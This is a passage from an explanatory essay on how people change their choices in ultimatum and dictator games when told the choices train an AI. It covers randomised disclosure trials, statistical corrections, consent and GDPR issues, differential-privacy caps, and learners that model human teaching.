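n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,090.

The 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a yes-or-no answer. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the 0.06 is the 6-point effect. (With the exact rates of 60% and 54%, the answer is about 1,065.) The company would need four times as many people to detect a 3-point effect.

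A trial of this size gives only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval around −6 would run from about −10 to −2. Dividing by 0.30 widens the interval, so the effect on readers could be from about −34 to −6.

If each person made only one decision, an experiment with groups of 110, about the size used in 2023, could reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more. But each person in the 2023 experiments responded to 12 unfair offers, and the effects were fairly large. Extra decisions help less than extra people, because someone who rejects $2 once will probably reject it again. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.5, collecting 12 answers from each person reduces the number of people needed from 1,090 to about 590.

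The company can reduce the noise further by including people's behaviour before the trial in its analysis, as Cen and colleagues did with listeners' behaviour during the warm-up session of their music experiment. The company can also make the groups unequal, which matters if the objection is to leaving people untold. If it has very many users and tells nearly all of them, about 545 untold people are enough to detect a difference of 6 points.

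### Correcting the averages

The simplest correction adds the measured difference back to the told group's average. It should do so separately for each size of offer, because people may react more strongly to some offers than to others:

| Offer | Untold group accepts | Told group accepts | Effect of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 35% | 31% | −4 points |
| $2 | 60% | 52% | −8 points |
| $3 | 85% | 79% | −6 points |
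| Average | 60% | 54% | −6 points |

Adding 6 points at every offer would make people look slightly too willing to accept $1 and not willing enough to accept $2. But correcting each offer separately would take more data, because detecting a 6-point effect requires about 1,090 people per group for each offer.

This correction becomes useful after the trial, when everyone receives the notice. During the trial, adding 6 points to the told group's 54% only gives the 60% that the company already knows from the untold group. If told users later accept $2 only 49% of the time, the company can add the same 6 points and estimate that unaware users would accept it 55% of the time. This assumes that the effect of the notice has not changed since the trial, so the company would have to repeat the trial now and then.

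Millions of later answers would not make the corrected figure much more precise, because the uncertainty in the correction remains. Adding or subtracting percentage points can also push rates near 0% or 100% outside that range. For offers that nearly everyone accepts, the company should adjust the odds of acceptance instead of the percentage.

### Estimating the teaching motive together with the preference

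A system that has to propose new kinds of split needs the preference behind the answers as well as an average. In the model with a dislike of unfairness, a, and a value of teaching, t, choices under a notice cannot separate the two. Randomised disclosure adds what was missing. The probability of accepting x dollars out of 10, where x is below 5, now depends on

k × [(1 + 2a)x − 10a − t × told],

where told is 1 for people who receive the notice and 0 for everyone else. The untold group's answers determine a and k, and the told group's answers then determine t. An untold cut-off of $2.50, for instance, implies that a is 0.5, and a told cut-off of $3.25 then implies that t is $1.50. To predict what unaware people would accept, the company keeps a and sets t to zero.

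This works only if the notice does not change *a*, because any rise in *a* would wrongly count as teaching in the model. If only 30% of the told group read the notice, a single *t* averages over people who have a teaching motive and people who don't, so the model should treat them separately.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated a different hidden motive in this way, the wish to please the researcher. Participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes and earned nothing, 1 cent or 4 cents per 100 points. Some people in the first two payment groups also read that they would do the researchers a favour by working harder, or less hard, than they normally would. The model included enjoyment of the task, the cost of effort and the value of pleasing the researchers. Pleasing them turned out to be worth about as much as an extra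 0.2 cents per 100 points.

To get this number, de Quidt and colleagues had to assume that the request made people completely certain of what the researchers wanted, and that higher pay did not change the wish to please. The model also performed badly outside the conditions used to estimate it. For the 4-cent group, which had received no such request, it estimated a belief of about −6.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. That estimate was noisy, but it is a good reason not to apply a t measured on $10 offers to splits of $1,000.

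### Why individual answers cannot be corrected

The company knows that 46% of the told group rejected their offers and that 40% would have done so without the notice, but it cannot tell which people the notice influenced. Perhaps the notice made 6% of the group reject offers they would otherwise have accepted, and changed nobody else's decision. In that case, the notice caused about 13% of the rejections (6 out of 46), but those rejections look exactly like the other 87%.

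The notice could also have influenced many more people. If 46% of the group switched from accepting to rejecting and 40% switched the other way, these same two averages would result. That is unlikely, but the averages alone cannot rule it out, so the notice could account for anywhere from 13% to 100% of the rejections.

A developer could restore the average by changing a random 13% of the rejections to acceptances. Even in the favourable case where nobody switched towards accepting, 87% of those changes would be wrong. These errors would hardly matter to a system that learns a single acceptance rate for everyone. But the correction is unsuitable for a system that builds a profile of each user, because it would learn false things about many of them.

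### Asking the same people twice

Researchers can see both of a person's answers by asking her once without the notice and once with it. The order matters, because players who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers after the training ended, WashU reported. Suppose people who start without the notice accept 60% of offers and then 54% with it, while people who start with the notice accept 54% and then only 56% after the company tells them that training has stopped. Averaging the two changes gives an effect of 4 points, when the true effect is 6.

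The company can avoid this by estimating the effect from everyone's first answers only. If another group never receives the notice, the company can use the second answers to measure how much of the effect carries over. If that group still accepts 60% while the people who have finished training accept 56%, the carry-over is 4 percentage points.

When the same people answer twice, asking first without the notice and then with it is safer than the reverse. De Quidt and colleagues used this order in one of their experiments, in which people made a choice and then repeated it after being asked to do more or less than they normally would. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% did the opposite. The average response was close to that in experiments with separate groups. But boredom, learning or news that breaks between the two rounds can still change the answers, so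 some people should answer twice without ever receiving the notice.

### Corrections from other tasks

A company with too few users to run its own trial may want to borrow a correction from a published experiment. Experiments on demand effects give another reason to think this is risky. De Quidt and colleagues used nearly identical wording in eleven tasks, telling some people that they would do the researchers a favour by doing more and others that they would do so by doing less. The gap between the two groups ranged from 0.23 standard deviations, when people pressed keys for 1 cent per 100 points, to 1.06, when they decided how much money to return to a partner. If the wish to please varies that much from task to task, a teaching motive measured in the ultimatum game is unlikely to be equally strong when people allocate delivery slots or kidneys.

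Habits from other systems, like those the music listeners may have brought from Spotify, can also make the measured effect too small. Many people in the group that isn't told may already assume that every app learns from them, and would then behave partly as if they had been told.

### Bounds from deliberate hints

When researchers cannot observe behaviour free of some influence, they can sometimes estimate a range for that behaviour by pushing people in both directions. In the dictator game, de Quidt and colleagues told one group that they expected people who saw these instructions to give more than they normally would, and told another that they expected people to give less. If these hints are at least as strong as any hint in the ordinary instructions, the average amount people would give if they weren't trying to please the researchers lies between the two groups' averages.

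The wording is truthful because each group's instructions include the hint itself, so the researchers really can expect one group to give more and the other less.

Across seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, the gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In an ultimatum game over $1, responders demanded at least 36 cents on average after the hint to ask for less, and 41 cents after the hint to ask for more. When the researchers said that people would do them a favour by demanding less or more, the limits widened to 34 and 47 cents. The limits would be misleading if hints pushed people the wrong way. In the dictator game, people who read no hint gave 31.3 cents, slightly less than the 31.8 cents given by those whose hint was to give less, though chance can easily explain so small a difference.

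To check whether a wish to please explains the effect of their notice, the app's developers could give each hint to a random part of the told group and of the untold group. If acceptance ranged from 52% to 56% in the told group and from 57% to 62% in the untold group, the effect of the notice would lie between 52 − 62 = −10 points and 56 − 57 = −1 point. Since this range excludes zero, a wish to please could not explain the whole effect. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects and that bounds work well where doubts remain.

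Hints cannot safely replace the untold group. The company could tell everyone about the training, hint to some people that it expects more rejections and to others that it expects fewer, and assume that unaware behaviour lies in between. But while a hint can override a guess about what the researchers want, it cannot cancel a motive to teach the system. A user who hears that the company expects her to accept $2 still knows that rejecting it will teach the system. Acceptance might be 50% with one hint and 57% with the other, while unaware people accept 60% of the time. Without an untold group, the company would not discover that the unaware rate was outside its range.

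### Whether anyone may be left untold

In the published experiments, researchers solved this fairly cleanly by not training an AI on the control groups' answers. They had no training to disclose to those groups, so they said nothing false by not mentioning it. An app company that copied this design would still have to tell users in the EU what it did with their answers, for example that it studied how people respond to offers.

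If the company uses the untold group to correct its model, their answers help determine which offers the system makes. The company could argue that taking a single average from the group is more like checking a thermometer than training. But if it applies the correction to 100,000 later answers from told users, each untold user has about 90 times as much influence on the result as a told user. With 1,090 people in the untold group, one answer moves the group's average, and with it the correction, by about 0.09 points, while each told answer moves the result by 0.001 points.

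Correcting the model therefore almost certainly counts as using the answers for training. Under Article 13 of the GDPR, the company would also have to state it as a purpose. If the company only measures the effect and publishes it, the answers from people who were not told don't train anything in the ordinary sense, though they may still influence what the company decides to build.

Some people in a group that is not told about AI training would refuse it if they knew. Ajmani and colleagues' interviewees said that many contributors were unaware of the training and would not agree to it if informed. One interviewee, a volunteer moderator who did know, insisted that her continued work should not count as consent. People may also resent finding out late. *Move Fast and Mend Things* quotes a commenter who had "only just found out" that an AI company had been training on a platform's posts and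 comments for two years.

These potential refusers are a statistical problem as well. If people in the told group can object and drop out of the data, while the untold group still includes people who would have objected, the difference between the groups partly reflects who consented. Asking the untold group for permission after the trial would help with both problems. The company could then exclude refusers from both groups, although some people might refuse only because they were annoyed at not being told earlier.

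Medical researchers face a similar question in trials with a Zelen design, which assigns patients at random before asking for consent. *Zelen design clinical trials* explains that when these trials compare a new treatment with usual care, researchers seek consent only from the patients offered the new treatment. The others receive usual care without a formal research consent procedure.

*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* gives a strong reason for this design. If the trial included only people who actively agreed to receive outreach, its result would have "questionable validity and generalizability". The ethics boards still had to waive the usual requirement for consent, and by July 2016 the trial had enrolled about 4,000 people. *Perceived study-induced influence on the control group in a randomized controlled trial*, a study of support after stroke,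 objects to the design because withholding such vital information would be ethically unacceptable.

The app company has a weaker case than the suicide researchers, because its trial would not save lives and it could get some of the information in other ways. The comparison is also imperfect. In a Zelen trial, researchers ask for consent from the people who are offered something new, and the untold patients get the care they would have had anyway. But if the company corrects its model with the untold group's answers, it uses those people's data in a new way without asking them.

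### Designs that tell everyone, sooner or later

Published experiments have used only some of the possible designs. The others are proposals that follow from the same logic or from medical practice, and the studies described here did not test them on AI training:

| Design | Who knows about the training | What the company can estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untold group whose data train nothing | The told group | Effect of giving notice | Published (Treiman and colleagues) |
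| Untold group whose data correct the model | The told group | Unaware behaviour | Proposal |
| Different wording for different people | Everyone | Effect of the wording | Published for music recommendations (Cen and colleagues) |
| Different prominence for different people | Everyone who reads the notice | Unaware behaviour, by extrapolation | Proposal |
| Staggered notice | Everyone by the end | Effect of giving notice, until the last group receives it | Proposal |
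| Consenting panel | Panel members, in general terms | Effect of a specific notice on volunteers | Proposal, modelled on medical trials |

Varying the prominence of the notice is the most attractive of the proposals, because every user receives one. The company could randomly assign users to see the same text on a settings page, on the sign-up screen or beside the offer. Suppose 10%, 30% and 50% of people read these versions, and acceptance is 58%, 54% and 50% respectively. Acceptance falls by 2 percentage points for every additional 10% of people who read the notice. Extending this trend to zero readers gives 60%, the same as the untold group, even though the company gave everyone the notice.

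The extrapolation assumes that all readers react alike. The few people who read a notice on a settings page may care more than most, and if they react by 40 points instead of 20, the true unaware rate is 62%. The company also needs versions of the notice that differ in how many people read them. Changing the length may not help, because people in *Opting In?* spent about as long on brief notices as on detailed ones. Even the least prominent version has to meet the legal standard, so the company cannot hide the notice to bring readership closer to zero.

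With a staggered notice, the company tells everyone about the training, but at different times. It might randomly assign each user to one of eight weeks. In week four, it can compare users who have received the notice with those who haven't, and because the timing is random, news or holidays affect both groups equally. Users move only from unaware to aware, which avoids the worst carry-over. The company should train only on answers that users give after their own notice, because EU law would have required it to disclose any plan to train on earlier answers when it collected them. By week nine everyone has received the notice, so the company has no comparison group and cannot tell whether the effect later fades.

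The third option is a small panel of volunteers. Its closest medical model is an adapted Zelen design, with two stages of consent. *The adapted Zelen was a feasible design to trial exercise* describes its use with survivors of myeloma, a blood cancer. Everyone first agreed to join a lifestyle study. The researchers then assigned people to groups at random, told only the exercise group about the exercise programme, and asked that group for a second consent. Those who declined stayed in the lifestyle study.

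The app company could likewise ask users to join a panel and agree that it may use some of their answers to train or correct an AI, without saying which ones until later. It would then randomly choose which members saw the specific notice before they answered. Nobody's data would enter the model without permission, but members who didn't see the notice would still know that training was possible, so the measured effect of awareness would probably be too small.

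Volunteers may also be unusual. Suppose panel members accept 66% of unfair offers without the notice and 54% with it, and 60% of them read it. The notice then lowers acceptance by 20 points among those who read it (12 / 0.60). If only 30% of ordinary users read the notice, their correction is 6 points rather than the panel's 12, and an observed acceptance rate of 54% becomes 60%, not 66%. That figure is right only if readers on the panel react to the notice as strongly as readers outside it.

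## Telling everyone while weakening the reason to behave differently

Randomised disclosure leaves some people uninformed, at least for a while. A developer who wants to avoid that can tell everyone about the training and try to weaken their reason to behave differently because of it.

The responder in the earlier example has a dislike of unfairness (a) of 0.5 and thinks it is worth $1.50 to teach the AI a lesson (t). Out of $10, she accepts $2.50 or more when she doesn't know about the training and $3.25 or more when she does. The aim is to tell her truthfully about the training and still bring her minimum back to $2.50.

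In a good design, everything the developer tells people must be true, people must be able to refuse before their data are used for training, and there should be evidence that after being told, they behave as they would if unaware.

| Design | Is every statement true? | Could a person refuse in time? | Evidence that it restores unaware behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a random 5% of choices | Yes, if the developer leaves the rest unused | Yes, before choosing | Indirect and mixed |
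| Cap each person's influence | Yes, but it is hard to explain | Yes, before choosing | Indirect and mixed |
| Pay people so that truthful answers are best | Yes | Yes, before choosing | Weak in theory, because the teaching motive remains |
| Raise the stakes of the choice | Yes | Yes, though refusing may cost money | Poor, because higher stakes also change behaviour |
| Give general notice months ahead | Yes | Yes, but many people will have missed or forgotten it | Some, for people who do not read the notice |
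| Ask permission afterwards | Yes, with careful instructions | Before training, but after choosing | Strong for each choice, but refusals can bias the sample |

### Training on a random few choices

Suppose the money-splitting app tells its users:

"We will train our system on 5% of choices. We will draw them at random after everyone has chosen."

The responder's lesson now reaches the AI one time in 20, so its expected value to her falls from $1.50 to 7.5 cents. Her cut-off becomes

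(10 × 0.5 + 0.075) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 5.075 ÷ 2 ≈ $2.54,

which is only 4 cents above her unaware cut-off.

This works only if the app pays for every choice, but experimenters often pay for just one round, drawn at random. If one choice in 20 pays and one in 20 trains the AI, she divides both sides of her calculation by 20 and her cut-off stays at $3.25. In their 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues paid for one answer in 24 but told people that all their answers would train the AI. Teaching the AI therefore counted for much more than if every answer had paid.

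A more serious problem is that a smaller training set gives each choice in it more weight. If the company records 20,000 choices and trains on 1,000, each of the 1,000 has 20 times the influence it would have if the company used them all. Each recorded choice therefore has a 5% chance of having 20 times the influence, and its average influence stays the same. The draw should reassure people who care whether the company uses their answer, but people who care how much their answer affects the system have no reason to change their minds.

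The company should also select people at random rather than individual choices. Otherwise, someone who makes 24 choices, each with a 5% chance of selection, has a 71% chance that at least one of them will train the AI. The company must not use data from the other 95% even to tune or test the model, because those data would then shape the system too and the notice would be false.

The company can check whether the draw works by varying the percentage. It could tell some users 5%, others 50% and others 100%, and keep its word to each group. If people weigh the chance as the model predicts, responders like this one should have cut-offs of about $2.54, $2.88 and $3.25, which lie on a straight line that reaches $2.50 at 0%. If all three groups stay at $3.25, the draw has had no effect.

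### Capping each person's influence

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. A developer achieves it by adding randomness, so that any given result is almost as likely with her real answers as with different ones. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, define it in terms of what people want from the result. Take any way of scoring results that never goes below zero. A computation is ε-differentially private if, whenever one person's data change,

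expected score after the change ≤ exp(ε) × expected score before it.

With ε = 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so changing her answers can raise a responder's expected score by at most about 10.5%, no matter what she wants from the system.

McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out in 2007 that people with a limited effect on the outcome also have a limited incentive to lie. Let the worst possible system score 0 for the responder and the best score 1. Write T for her expected score if she answers truthfully and L for her expected score if she misreports, which here means rejecting offers she would have accepted if unaware. The definition implies that L ≤ exp(ε) × T, so

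L − T ≤ (1 − exp(−ε)) × L ≤ 1 − exp(−ε).

For ε = 0.1, she can gain at most 0.095 by misreporting. Pai and Roth give a looser limit of 2ε, or 0.2, and the lecture notes for the University of Pennsylvania course *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) give ε, or 0.1.

The dollar amounts depend on how much she cares about the system. If the best system is worth $1.50 more to her than the worst, she gains at most 14 cents by misreporting, and her cut-off is at most $2.57. If the difference is $15, she could gain up to $1.43, and her cut-off could be as high as $3.21, close to its original value.

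One standard way to achieve the limit is McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism. Suppose the AI must offer either $2 or $3, and each responder's answers count as one vote. The developer picks an offer at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε × votes ÷ 2). With ε = 0.1 and 600 votes to 500, the odds of picking the more popular offer are 148 to 1. If one voter switches sides, they fall to 134 to 1, a change by a factor of exp(0.1), as the definition allows. But with 60 votes to 50, the odds are only 1.65 to 1, and the developer would pick the less popular offer 38% of the time. With few participants, meeting the limit therefore makes the system much less accurate.

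The cap also has to cover everything a person contributes. If it covers each answer separately and someone gives 24 answers, the limit on their gain rises from 9.5% to 91% of the difference between the worst and best systems. If it covers each person but the company retrains every month, the limit reaches 70% after a year. Ten people who coordinate their answers could shift the outcome by up to 63%. These figures are worst cases, but a company that tells users "Your answers can change our system only slightly" has to make that true for all of a person's answers over the whole life of the system.

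Pai and Roth credit other researchers with noticing that if no answer changes the result much, every answer is almost as good for the participant as the truth. Differential privacy therefore removes a reason to misreport but doesn't give participants a reason to be truthful. In the ultimatum game they have one, because a responder who accepts $2 gets $2. A volunteer choosing between two hypothetical kidney patients has no comparable incentive to answer honestly.

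### Paying for truthful answers

Pai and Roth's remedy is to bind people to what they report. In their example, a company sells software to buyers who each state what it is worth to them. A differentially private rule sets one price, and everyone who stated at least that amount must buy. A buyer who exaggerates may have to pay more than the software is worth to her.

The grocery company could reverse this. Each customer states the smallest credit she would accept to give up her Friday slot, and a differentially private rule picks one credit for everybody. Customers who asked for that much or less move to Saturday and receive it. If a customer would move for €2 but asks for €5, and the company picks €3, she misses a deal worth €1 to her. Her answer strongly affects her own delivery but hardly affects anyone else's.

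Without the cap, payment rules do little to reduce the awareness effect. They reward a person for reporting what she wants, and once she knows about the training, what she wants includes teaching the AI. Suppose the money-splitting app asks the responder to name her smallest acceptable share before it shows her the offer. If she names $3.25 and the offer is $3, the app rejects it for her. She gives up 3 − 0.5 × 4 = $1 in value, but teaching the AI is worth $1.50 to her, so she prefers the rejection. Her answer is truthful, but it is still 75 cents higher than the one she would have given if unaware.

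The company could try to cancel the motive with a $1.50 bonus for accepting, which would bring her cut-off back to $2.50. But the bonus would also lower the cut-off from $2.50 to $1.75 for a neighbour who dislikes unfairness as much as she does but has no wish to teach. To set the right bonus, the company would have to know each person's t, and if it knew that, it could correct the data instead.

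### Raising the stakes of the choice itself

If teaching is worth a fixed amount to people, it should matter less when more money is at stake. With $100 to split instead of $10, and a lesson still worth $1.50, the responder's cut-off is (50 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = $25.75. That is 0.75 percentage points above the 25% she would demand if unaware, compared with 7.5 points in the $10 game.

The published experiments leave plenty of room to raise the stakes. In 2023 Treiman and colleagues paid people only 5% of what they earned in one round. Paying that round in full would multiply the stakes by 20, and the game would still be over only $10. In their dictator experiments, Klockmann and colleagues deliberately made the training matter by paying out only one of a dictator's 30 choices alongside the algorithm's decision. A developer who wants people to behave as if they were unaware of the training should do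 the opposite and tie the money to people's own choices.

But large stakes change what people do even when nobody mentions AI. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) used much larger sums than earlier studies and found that as the total rose, people became less likely to reject the same percentage of it, until rejections almost disappeared. High-stakes data may therefore be valid for a system that divides large sums, but for a system that divides $10, they will overstate people's tolerance of unfairness. They also contain less information, because if everyone accepts an offer of 20%, a learner cannot distinguish people who mind it slightly from people who mind it a great deal.

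High payments also weaken consent, because a volunteer who would lose $100 by declining the training is not very free to decline. The developer should let people who decline still play for the same money, and should leave their choices out of the data.

### Whether people weigh their influence

All of these designs rely on people comparing what they gain from a choice with what they achieve by teaching the AI. If people don't do this, halving their influence or doubling their pay may not change the awareness effect as predicted.

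The ultimatum players rejected unfair offers as often when training an AI they would never meet as when training one they would face. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that they ignored their influence, because someone can care about strangers and still care less about how she answers when her answer is unlikely to count. But concern for strangers undermines these designs in another way. Suppose one rejection raises a system's average offer by a hundredth of a cent, and the system then makes a million offers. The rejection moves $100 from proposers to responders. A careful altruist might have as much reason to teach a huge system as a small one, because her influence on each offer shrinks while the number of offers grows. Likewise, the difference between the best and worst systems could be worth thousands of dollars to her, and a 9.5% limit on her gain would hardly restrain her.

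Most people probably don't do this arithmetic. Treiman and colleagues concluded from their 2025 experiments that people rely more on intuition when they train AI. Someone who rejects a $2 offer because it feels wrong to teach an AI that $2 is fine may feel the same way when there is only a 5% chance that the AI will learn from their choice.

Klockmann and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when each person has less influence on the algorithm. The dictators in their experiment became more selfish when other people's choices also trained the algorithm, whether their own choices made up half of the data or 1% of it. They seem to have been reacting to shared responsibility more than calculating how much influence they had.

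So a design that tells people their data hardly matter may replace one shift in behaviour with another. In that experiment, the weight that dictators put on the recipient's payoff when they were ahead (β) was 0.394 if they supplied all the training data and 0.253 if they supplied 1% of it. A dictator with the first weight would give up €1 of her €8 to raise the recipient's payoff from €2 to €4.50, but one with the second would not. An algorithm trained on these choices would therefore infer different preferences for the same kind of person depending on how many others supplied data.

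The more selfish choices may be the ones people would make if they didn't know they were training AI. Klockmann and colleagues remark that dictators who trained an algorithm alone were unusual in putting a positive weight on the recipient's payoff even when the recipient earned more. Among dictators who supplied 1% of the training data, the estimated weight was −0.05, which is closer to what other studies find. But this evidence is weak, because dictators who supplied half of the data had almost the same weight despite having far more influence, and every dictator in the study knew about the training.

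In the ultimatum game, less responsibility would presumably make people accept more offers, which is the direction a developer wants, but the effect could be too large. If a notice about the 5% draw lowered the responder's cut-off to $2.20, the number would look plausible and the company couldn't tell that it was 30 cents too low. To find out, it would need to test the design at least once against a group that isn't told about training and whose answers aren't used for it.

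Klockmann and colleagues recommend that companies make people's responsibility for what algorithms learn explicit and prominent, which is the opposite of diluting it. A developer who follows this advice gives up on observing how people behave when they don't know they are training AI, but her contributors take their choices more seriously.

### Giving notice long before the choice

Early notice relies on people paying less attention to the training over time, so it does not require them to judge how much influence they have. The grocery company tells customers about the training when they open an account, and first asks for a Friday slot three months later. The company hopes that by then customers see the training as an ordinary fact about the app.

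Over those three months, a customer might still know that her behaviour trains AI but stop reacting to it, which is habituation in the proper sense. Or she might forget, in which case she would again be acting unaware. Her choices could look identical either way, but she can refuse when the company asks for her slot only if she remembers the training. If she has forgotten, her chance to refuse was at sign-up, and whether she used it depends on whether she took in the notice.

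The evidence is better for inattention than for habituation. The non-readers in *Opting In?* by Treiman and colleagues behaved much as if they were unaware, and the electricity customers returned to their old habits once the postcards stopped. WashU reported that players kept rejecting unfair offers after the training ended, but these players had practised doing so, and their behaviour may have outlasted the reason for it. Customers who answer a slot question every week get similar practice, unlike those who read a notice and then do nothing for three months.

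If a developer waits for her customers to get used to the training, they may also get better at influencing it. Many of the music listeners in the recommendation experiment described managing what apps learned about them, and they had presumably picked this up from years of use.

She can test this by randomly assigning new customers to get their first slot question a day, a month or three months after the notice. If the awareness effect fades, the longer the delay, the more behaviour should differ from that of the one-day group. Asking everyone afterwards whether they knew about the training would help to show whether customers had become used to it or had forgotten. If most had forgotten, the company should remind them that they can object, even though the reminder would make them aware of the training again when they next choose.

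### Asking permission after the choice

The surest way to record unaware behaviour is to mention the AI only after people have chosen. A lab running the dictator game could begin with a true but general statement:

"At the end, we will ask whether we may use your choices for another purpose. If you say no, we will delete them."

The rest works like the debriefing in the hardship-fund study, except that the lab also deletes the choices of anyone who does not answer. The opening statement might make some people suspicious, but it does not give them any particular behaviour to teach the AI.

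An ethics board would still have to accept the delay, and Article 13 does not allow it when a company in the EU collects personal data that it already plans to use for training. The design works only once per person, but a company could still use it for a purpose it had not planned when it collected the data, or at a shop terminal that never records who is answering and saves the choice only after the person gives permission.

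The main statistical weakness is that people decide whether to share their data after they have made their choices, so they can still influence what the AI learns by withholding their answers. Suppose 100 responders receive low offers without knowing about the training, and 60 accept. When the lab explains that an AI will learn which offers people tolerate, some of the 60 may regret accepting. If 15 of them refuse permission and everyone else agrees, the data contain 45 acceptances and 40 rejections, and the acceptance rate falls from 60% to 53%. That is about as low as the 54% in the invented app trial, where people saw a notice before choosing.

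*Opting In?* cannot show how often this would happen, because its participants decided about the training before they played. The lab still knows that 15 people refused, so it can work out that between 45% and 60% of all 100 accepted. It could also ask those who refuse whether it may add their choices to an anonymous total that is not used for training. If most of them agreed, comparing that total with the training data would show how far the refusals had biased the sample.

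## Learning from people who know they are teaching

A developer can also keep the notice and the choice unchanged and change the learner. If the learner's model of behaviour accounts for people knowing about the training and possibly trying to teach, their choices can still reveal what they want. For the responder who refuses anything below $3.25, such a learner could infer that she dislikes unfairness only moderately and is refusing partly to teach the AI, provided it has a good estimate of how much teaching matters to her.

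### A shared goal that only one player knows

The approach goes back to a 2016 paper on robots by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from her behaviour, usually on the assumption that she acts efficiently and ignores the observer. The researchers point out that efficiently making a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. A good teacher would also show it where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long.

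They therefore model learning as a game between a person and a robot. In each round both see the state of the world and act, and their actions determine the next state. Both then receive the same reward,

R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ).

Here θ describes what the person wants. She knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both try to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Because the robot's reward is the person's own, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither behaviour was programmed.

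In the researchers' example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she considered only her own turn. A robot that expected this would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

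Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the system learn quickly, even when this means less immediate reward. The strategic music listeners behaved in this way, and a responder who rejects $2 to teach an AI is making a similar trade.

### How people act when they are showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people really behave differently when they teach. In their model, a teacher considers what an observer would conclude from each possible demonstration:

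probability of a demonstration ∝ (probability the observer would then give to the true goal)^c.

The number c measures how carefully the teacher chooses her examples. For example, 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are both lists of even numbers, but the second is a much better way to teach "even numbers" because it rules out "the number 2".

In the first experiment, 60 people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one if a partner who saw their path did well at the same task. People who were showing a partner what to do chose the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task.

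The second experiment, with another 60 people, used tiles in three colours. Stepping on a colour was either safe or lost the participant two points, and participants knew which colours were safe. People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it wandered across several safe colours and walked in loops. On average, they returned 1.38 times to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. Both groups won about the same number of points.

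The researchers then gave the paths to a standard learning algorithm that assumes people are only doing the task. It recovered the tiles' true values better when people were showing the task than when they were only doing it. So people who know they are teaching can produce better training data, even for an algorithm that doesn't account for their knowing.

The ultimatum responder's teaching had the opposite effect, nearly doubling the estimate of her dislike of unfairness. One likely reason is the range of possible estimates. Ho and colleagues capped the algorithm's estimate for each coloured tile at zero, the true value of a safe tile, so it could not overshoot however often someone walked over a safe tile. A dislike of unfairness has no such cap, so extra rejections can push the estimate well past the true value. The people demonstrating in Ho and colleagues' study also earned money when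 their partner learned accurately, while the ultimatum players earned nothing for conveying their true preferences.

### Reading one rejection in two ways

Suppose a responder is equally likely to be fair-minded or selfish, and the two kinds of people reject an offer of $3 out of $10 at these rates:

| | Unaware of the training | Aware of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-minded | 50% | 80% |
| Selfish | 20% | 60% |

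An aware responder rejects $3. A learner that uses the unaware rates calculates

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 71%

as the probability that she is fair-minded. With the correct rates, the answer is

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

The rejection is weaker evidence than the first learner thinks, because most selfish people also reject the offer when they know about the training.

More answers make the mistake worse. Suppose she gets the offer ten times and rejects it six times, which is typical of an aware selfish person. If her answers are independent, the learner using the unaware rates assigns a 97% probability to her being fair-minded, while the learner using the correct rates assigns 26%.

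A developer might notice from the overall rejection rate that something was wrong. In this example, unaware people would reject between 20% and 50% of the time, whatever the mix of fair-minded and selfish people. An aware group that is half fair-minded rejects 70% of the time, which no mix of unaware people would produce.

Even with the correct rates, the developer needs roughly twice as many answers, because awareness has made the two kinds of people more alike and each answer carries only about half as much information about which kind of person gave it. She also has to obtain the aware rates, and randomised notices are one source.

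### Which wrong assumption costs more

Early results favoured learners that expect teaching. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues solved larger versions of the game between person and robot in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their solutions, the person teaches, the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching, and she gets more of what she wants.

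But a developer may not know whether people are teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it does more harm to assume wrongly that a person is teaching or to assume wrongly that she is not. They call a person literal if she pursues her goal without trying to teach, and a robot literal if it assumes that the person is literal.

Suppose a robot has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching a person. If it is allowed, a literal person, who is just walking, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Both take the pavement if grass is forbidden. Starting from even odds, a robot that sees someone on the pavement becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is literal, and certain if it assumes the person is teaching. If the person was just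 walking, the robot should be only 67% sure.

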